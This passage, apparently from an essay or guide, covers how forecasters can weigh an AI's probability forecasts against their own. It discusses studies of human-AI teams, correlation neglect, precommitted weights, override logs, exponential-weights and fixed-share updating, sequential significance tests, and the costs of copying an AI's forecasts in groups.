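The company's AI received the highest weight on one measure and the lowest on the other, so the experiment is poor evidence that people prefer either kind of adviser. The first measure counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the person's first forecast. Since it produced higher weights, people probably moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was large. In older experiments with human advisers, by contrast, people discounted advice more the further it was from their own opinion.

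In one part of the experiment, people saw forecasts from both AIs. The people's final forecasts missed by 30.3 on average, while a simple average of the two AIs' forecasts would have missed by 25.0. That comparison uses only one round per person, but it suggests people made the forecast worse by including their own opinion.

Many people didn't look at the AI's forecast if it took any effort. When they had to type a four-character code to see it, they did so in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and a time limit, the figure fell to 25%, partly because some ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 people never saw the AI's forecast in any of the ten rounds that required a code.

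### Whether people with an AI beat the AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI on many kinds of tasks. On average, people with an AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The team had found the same pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI.

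This comparison slightly understates how well the combinations did, because the "better of the two" is whichever scored higher in that experiment, often partly by luck. The results also varied widely between experiments, and few concerned forecasting. But the conclusion agrees with Ming's averages. If the AI is better than you, you can improve a lot by consulting it and still do worse than if you had copied it.

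That need not conflict with the finding by Alur and colleagues that mixing an AI's forecasts with more accurate market prices beat the prices alone, because they used a fixed formula. People can have useful information and still waste it by giving their own view 20% of the weight on one question and 90% on the next. But a formula doesn't guarantee a gain. In a tournament that ranked new business ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that averaging the best human's predictions with the best language model's did not improve on the model alone. The same was true of every other human-model pairing it examined.

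*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found that human–AI teams did better when people received both the AI's explanations and feedback on outcomes. Among studies with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 standard deviations, though the interval ran from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. An earlier survey found that only 6 of 124 studies told people how their decisions turned out, so most participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. You will get that feedback only as questions resolve.

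Good Judgment argues that superforecasters working with AI will produce the best forecasts. That may be true, but none of these trials tested superforecasters with a leading AI forecaster.

### Whether they rely on it more when it is right

People can beat the AI by overriding it only if they do so mainly when it is wrong. The forecasting trials give only indirect evidence about whether people can do this. In the trial by Schoenegger and colleagues, the bad assistant's forecast of the number of refugees and migrants was 471% too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group. They may have recognised and rejected the bad number, or their own guesses may have been just as bad.

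*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people trust AI too little in general. It found substantial undertrust in ChatBench, a dataset in which people answered test questions alone and with a chatbot. Skilled forecasters don't seem to be copying AIs either. Spiro found no sign that language models' biases had spread to Metaculus's crowd forecasts, after accounting for people and models both following the news. But the crowd forecast is a median, so a minority who copied AIs might not have shifted it.

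People can also make the opposite mistake, correlation neglect, by treating the AI's evidence as new when they have already seen it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how this double-counting can cancel the benefit of good advice. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* reports that MIT researchers found the harm increases with the AI's ability, because a more capable AI reinforces the person's belief more strongly. They also found that a little undertrust can help.

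The running example shows why. Suppose the base rate is 20% and the AI has seen all your evidence, so the right forecast is its 60%. If you treat your evidence as separate and add it to the AI's, you get 72%. If you also undervalue the AI's evidence, counting only 70% of it in log odds, the two mistakes cancel and you get 60%. But you can't rely on them cancelling, and if you came to trust the AI more without noticing the overlap, your forecast would be worse.

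### Keeping to the right weight

The simplest correction is to write down your own forecast before you look at the AI's. Suppose you would have said 30%, but you see the AI's 60% first and it pulls your forecast up to 45%. If you then average the two equally, you get 52.5%, which gives the AI three-quarters of the weight instead of half. Unless you recorded your forecast beforehand, you also can't calculate your weight of advice or find out later whether your opinion was useful.

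This has a drawback, because people in the calorie experiments did better when they had no opinion to defend. You can address it by fixing the weight in advance too. If you have decided to give the AI 82% of the weight, as in the example with a correlation of 0.8, your final forecast is 55%, however attached you are to your 30%. The rule can include exceptions, such as checking the sources of any forecast above 95%, provided you write them down before you see the AI's forecast. It should also require you to consult the AI every time, not just when you feel unsure.

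If you find it hard to follow the rule, you can give both numbers to a colleague without saying which is yours. People are much more willing to average when neither estimate is their own.

You will sometimes have a good reason to depart from the calculated forecast. It helps to write that reason in a sentence, and to accept it only if you could check it or explain it to someone who didn't share your view of the question. Good reasons include "The AI missed the judge's postponement of the hearing" and "It forecast a confidential filing, but the question requires a public one." "60% seems too high" only repeats that you disagree. "It was wrong about the last one" is a good reason only if you know what went wrong and can see the same problem here.

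A total ban on unexplained changes may be too strict to last. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. You could allow yourself to move the calculated forecast by up to five percentage points without giving a reason. If the calculated forecast was exactly right, this would worsen your expected Brier score by at most 0.0025, while going from the calculated 55% back to your original 30% would worsen it by 0.0625.

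None of these trials tested the whole procedure, so the argument for it depends on the separate findings and the arithmetic. The procedure takes a few minutes per question and leaves a written record of every override, which you can score once the questions resolve.

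## Updating the weight as questions resolve

You can use the written record to check whether the weight you fixed at the start was right, and change it if it wasn't.

### What to log

Each question needs one entry, which you complete before you know the outcome. For OpenAI's filing it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | Public filing before 15 March |
| Your forecast before seeing the AI's | 30% |
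| The AI's forecast and version | 60%, February version |
| Combined forecast | 55% |
| Override and reason | 41%, because the AI missed the judge's postponement of the hearing |
| Outcome | Blank until the question resolves |

The AI's version matters because you will want to discount its old record after an update. You should also log every question on which you consult it, because if you add entries from memory, you will probably remember its spectacular mistakes and forget the dull questions it got right.

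### Multiplying by the probability of what happened

The simplest way to update the weights comes from Bayes' rule. When a question resolves, you multiply each source's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so they add up to 1. If a source gave an event an 80% chance, you multiply its weight by 0.8 if the event happened and by 0.2 if it didn't.

Suppose you and the AI start with equal weights and three events occur:

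| Event | The AI's forecast | Yours | The AI's weight afterwards | Yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 60% | 57% | 43% |
| Second | 70% | 60% | 61% | 39% |
| Third | 90% | 70% | 67% | 33% |

The AI's three probabilities multiply to 0.504 and yours to 0.252, so its weight is now twice yours. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, your forecast for OpenAI's filing would be 50%.

That is a large change for three questions, and the AI's weight could easily have fallen instead. It would have dropped to 34% if the third event had not happened. A source that gives 0% to an event that then happens loses all its weight and can never regain any.

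The weights move this fast because the rule is designed to identify which of the two sources is giving the true chances, on the assumption that one of them is. The ratio of the weights grows exponentially with the lead in total log score. If the AI's head-to-head score against you averages +5, the ratio after 100 questions will be about 150 to 1, and your forecast will have almost no influence.

A rule that picks out a single best forecaster is fine if your forecasts add nothing to the AI's, but a mistake if each of you has information the other lacks. In the test by Alur and colleagues, the market was more accurate than their AI, yet the best mixture gave the AI a third of the weight. Over 1,610 questions, a single-winner rule would have given the market nearly all the weight.

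You can avoid this by including mixtures of the two forecasters as candidates. Instead of two candidates, you use eleven, which give the AI 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the weight. You update them by the same rule and average their forecasts. The rule will still settle on one candidate eventually, but that candidate can be a mixture. Each event also changes the AI's average share less, because neighbouring mixtures make similar forecasts. The same three events raise it from 50% to only 57%.

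### Exponential weights and their guarantee

Computer scientists developed a similar rule in online learning, where a program combines forecasts from several sources and adjusts their weights as each outcome arrives. As *Online prediction of ovarian cancer* (2009) explains, this approach requires no assumptions about how the outcomes come about. The sources can be biased, correlated or changing, and none of them has to be right.

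The exponential-weights method multiplies each source's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is the source's score on the latest question (lower is better) and η sets how quickly the weights change. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the source gave to the actual outcome, and η is 1, the multiplier is that probability. Bayes' rule is therefore a special case, as Koolen and van Erven (2010) point out in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*.

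For the Brier score, the right η is 2. The three events then give the AI a weight of 63%, slightly less than before. A single forecast can cut a source's weight by a factor of at most 7.4 relative to a source that forecast perfectly, so assigning 0% to an event that happens no longer reduces the source's weight to zero.

The method's main attraction is that it limits how far your total score can fall behind that of whichever source turns out best. The reason is easiest to see with Bayes' rule. In the example, your combined forecasts for the three events would have been 70%, 66% and 82%, which multiply to 0.378, exactly the average of the two sources' products, 0.504 and 0.252. An average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one, so your product can never be less than half the better source's. In log score, the most you can fall behind is ln 2, or 0.69. With N sources the limit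 is ln N, and Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) note that it doesn't depend on the number of questions.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, proved the equivalent result for the Brier score, and showed that no method can guarantee less. In the units used here, the limit for two sources is 0.35 in total. (The guarantee requires a slight adjustment to the weighted average. With equal weights, your 30% and the AI's 60% give 45.4% instead of 45%.)

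| Questions resolved | Most you can lose per question, compared with the better source |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.003 |
| 300 | 0.001 |

After 20 questions the guarantee is weak. In the running example, you could do worse than the AI by nearly half its lead over you. An equal split would be expected to lose only about 0.004 per question, well inside that limit, but its total loss has no limit. In the earlier example, where the AI scored 0.08 and you scored 0.20, an equal split lost 0.028 per question, or 0.56 over 20 questions and 8.4 over 300.

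You can improve the guarantee by basing the starting weights on what you already know. If you give the AI a starting weight of 80% because of the live tests, you can't lose more than 0.11 in total relative to the AI. But you could lose up to 0.80 relative to your own forecasts if you turn out to be the better forecaster.

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on the odds of eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. The combined forecasts' total stayed close to the best bookmaker's throughout, although some bookmakers were poor and the best one kept changing. The results looked the same when the weights stayed fixed during matches played at the same time. That is encouraging for your log, in which many questions will be open at once, although you may have only twenty results rather than thousands.

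### When the AI keeps changing

Both rules keep counting old results, which is a problem if the builder replaces the AI every few months. Suppose the AI has outscored you by 5 points per question for 100 questions, and is then replaced by a version that scores 5 points per question worse than you. Ignoring luck, the weights would take another 100 questions to become equal again.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed a method for this situation, called fixed share. After each ordinary update, you take a small fraction α of the total weight and hand it out again in the starting proportions:

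new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α × starting weight

With α at 2% and equal starting weights, neither source's weight can fall below 1%. In the same example, the AI's weight would level off at about 83% instead of approaching 100%, and it would fall below half about 25 questions after the bad update. The drawback is that your own forecast gets too much weight while the AI is more accurate.

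*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that α = 0 gives Bayes' rule and α = 1 keeps the starting weights forever. A natural choice for α is the number of times you expect a different source to become the better one, divided by the number of questions, so one change every 20 questions gives 5%.

Fixed share also has a guarantee, against the much harder standard of someone who knew in advance when to switch sources and which one to use each time. Using Koolen and van Erven's version of the bound, I calculate that fixed share could trail that person by up to 10.8 in log score over 60 questions with two switches.

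That is 18 head-to-head points per question, about the same as the gap between bots and Pros in early 2025. With a log of this size, the guarantee adds almost nothing to the case for fixed share, so the reason to use it is that it adapts sensibly.

Fixed share suits unannounced changes. If your log shows when the version changed, you can keep α at zero between version changes and return a larger share of the weight, perhaps a quarter, to the starting proportions at each one. A version change may make any correction you have fitted to the AI's forecasts out of date too. Koolen and van Erven developed variants that also reset what each source has learned whenever the weights reset. This helps if the new period is different, but it discards useful data if nothing important has changed.

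### Checking for significance after every question

You can update the weights as often as you like, because they don't commit you to a final judgment about which forecaster is better. Some decisions do require that judgment, such as whether to pay for the AI or stop making your own forecasts. If you check the log after every question and decide as soon as the AI's lead becomes statistically significant, you are more likely to mistake luck for skill than if you test once at a point chosen in advance.

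Each check is another chance to mistake luck for skill, so repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. A standard test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if you run it once, at the end. When they could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the rate rose to 12%, and with more checks it reached about 15%.

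Their solution works like a series of bets. You start with an imaginary dollar and bet against the claim that your forecasts are at least as good as the AI's. For OpenAI's filing, the claim implies that the true chance is at most 45%, the break-even point between your 30% and the AI's 60%. You then pick a probability on the AI's side of 45%. Henzi and Ziegel often go three-quarters of the way from one forecast to the other, which here is 52.5%. The bet pays as follows:

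- If OpenAI files, you multiply your money by 52.5/45, or 1.17.
- If it doesn't, you multiply your money by 47.5/55, or 0.86.

The bet is fair if the true chance is 45%, and you lose on average if it is lower. So if the claim holds on every question, you have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often you check. If you reach $20, you can stop and reject the claim at the 5% level.

The three events that doubled the AI's weight relative to yours would turn your dollar into only $1.18. If every question were like the filing question and the AI's 60% were always the correct probability, reaching $20 would take about 90 questions on average, and sometimes many more. A single check planned for 84 questions would succeed four times in five. Overlapping questions weaken the test further, because you have to place each bet before you know how the earlier ones turned out.

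Reaching $20 also shows only that the AI was better on at least some questions, which could be true of an AI that is worse overall. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival every Sunday and much worse on all other days. Choe and Ramdas prefer to estimate the average gap in accuracy between the two forecasters. Their method, a confidence sequence, produces a range after every question, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true average gap up to that point.

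Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. If your score differences are roughly bell-shaped, with the usual standard deviation of 0.17, an ordinary 95% interval after 20 questions extends 0.075 on either side of the measured lead. A confidence sequence tuned for 20 questions extends about 0.115. You couldn't distinguish a true lead of 0.0375 from zero with either.

Choe and Ramdas compared bookmakers' odds with forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight on 25,165 baseball games. The bookmakers were better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in Brier score, and the range consistently excluded zero only from about the 10,000th game. You will usually have to choose a weight long before you can tell which forecaster is more accurate.

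### Scoring your overrides

An override needs its own score, because you can't tell from the rest of the log whether you were right to depart from the rule. The score should compare your final number with the calculated one on the same question. Comparing questions you overrode with questions you didn't isn't a fair test, since you may override mostly on the hard ones.

In the example log, you lowered the calculated 55% to 41%. If OpenAI doesn't file in time, the override improves your Brier score by 0.134. If it does file, the override worsens your score by 0.146. You average these differences over all your overrides, and you can also average them separately for each kind of reason, such as facts the AI missed or questions it misread.

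Henzi and Ziegel's test also works on a subset of questions, as long as you can tell which questions belong to it when you forecast. To test overrides this way, you need to log each one and its reason before the outcome is known. If you classify the reasons afterwards, you will be tempted to treat the failures as special cases.

You will rarely be able to tell from outcomes alone whether your overrides help. Even if 41% were exactly the right forecast every time, you would need nearly 400 overrides of this size for an 80% chance of showing that they help. Checking your reasons is quicker, because you can find out within days whether the judge postponed the hearing and whether the AI changes its forecast when you tell it. If half of your reasons turn out to be false, you should override less, regardless of the scores so far.

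### What constant deference costs

If you decide from the log to copy the AI and stop making your own forecasts, your accuracy may improve, but you lose the evidence you need to judge when to reconsider. You can still calculate the AI's Brier score, but without your own forecasts to compare it with, you can't tell whether a bad month came from hard questions or a bad update to the AI. You will probably also get worse at forecasting and at noticing when the AI has missed something.

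A compromise is to keep making your own forecasts on some of the questions, perhaps one in four. Picking them at random keeps you from choosing the ones you find easy or interesting. The comparison then builds up slowly. With the earlier figures, the record counted for as much as your starting estimate after 32 shared questions, and reaching 32 would now take about 128 questions in the log.

The harm is greater in a group. Suppose five colleagues each start at 30% on OpenAI's filing, give the AI's 60% a weight of 82%, and tell you 55%. Most of what you hear is one AI's forecast repeated five times, though it looks like five independent views. If you treated the reports as independent evidence and started from a base rate of 20%, you would get odds of about 700 to 1 in favour. Neyman warns about the same mistake with correlated medical tests, but here the colleagues have hidden the correlation.

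The group's average also reflects less of what each member knows. If one colleague hears something that lowers their own forecast from 30% to 10%, the number they report falls by less than four points, and the average of the five falls by less than one. Members' errors also stop cancelling out, because an outdated article that misleads the AI now skews everyone's forecast.

The damage can spread further if people who copy the AI also trade in prediction markets. Their trades move the price towards the AI's forecast, and another AI that reads the price may then appear to confirm that forecast.

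A group can still use a single AI, because the harm comes from copying its forecasts without saying so. If everyone knows that a forecast came from the AI, they can count it once and correct it in one place when it proves wrong.

### Reporting two numbers

Some forecasters therefore report two probabilities. Their independent view is what they would say if they hadn't seen anyone else's forecast, and their overall view takes the other forecasts into account. For example, your independent view might be 30%, and your overall view 55% after seeing the AI's 60%.

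Anyone combining the group's forecasts can then use the independent views and add the AI's forecast once. They can also ask what evidence each forecast is based on. If the base rate is 20% and the five colleagues all read the same articles as the AI, the combined forecast should stay at 60%. If each colleague has separate evidence that the AI lacks, it should be about 96%. Someone who saw only five reports of 55% would have no reason to ask about the evidence.

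Reporting both numbers also makes it easier to admit that you are deferring. Someone who has to defend a single number may invent reasons for a forecast that came from the AI, or keep a worse forecast because they can argue for it.

One objection is that people can't keep the two views separate for long. After months of reading an AI's forecasts, you will start to anticipate them, and your independent forecast of 30% may drift towards the number you expect from the AI. Writing your forecast down before seeing the AI's prevents only the most direct influence. People whose independent forecasts are public may also move them closer to the AI's to avoid looking foolish.

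Two numbers can also confuse people. A reader may quote the 30% as your forecast when you would bet at 55%, and a number you don't believe is of little use to someone making a decision.

These are good reasons to label the numbers clearly and treat the independent view as only partly independent, but even two imperfectly separated numbers preserve information that a single blended number loses. Which one to give depends on how the other person will use it. A colleague deciding whether to buy shares needs your 55%, while a colleague averaging the team's forecasts needs your 30%.
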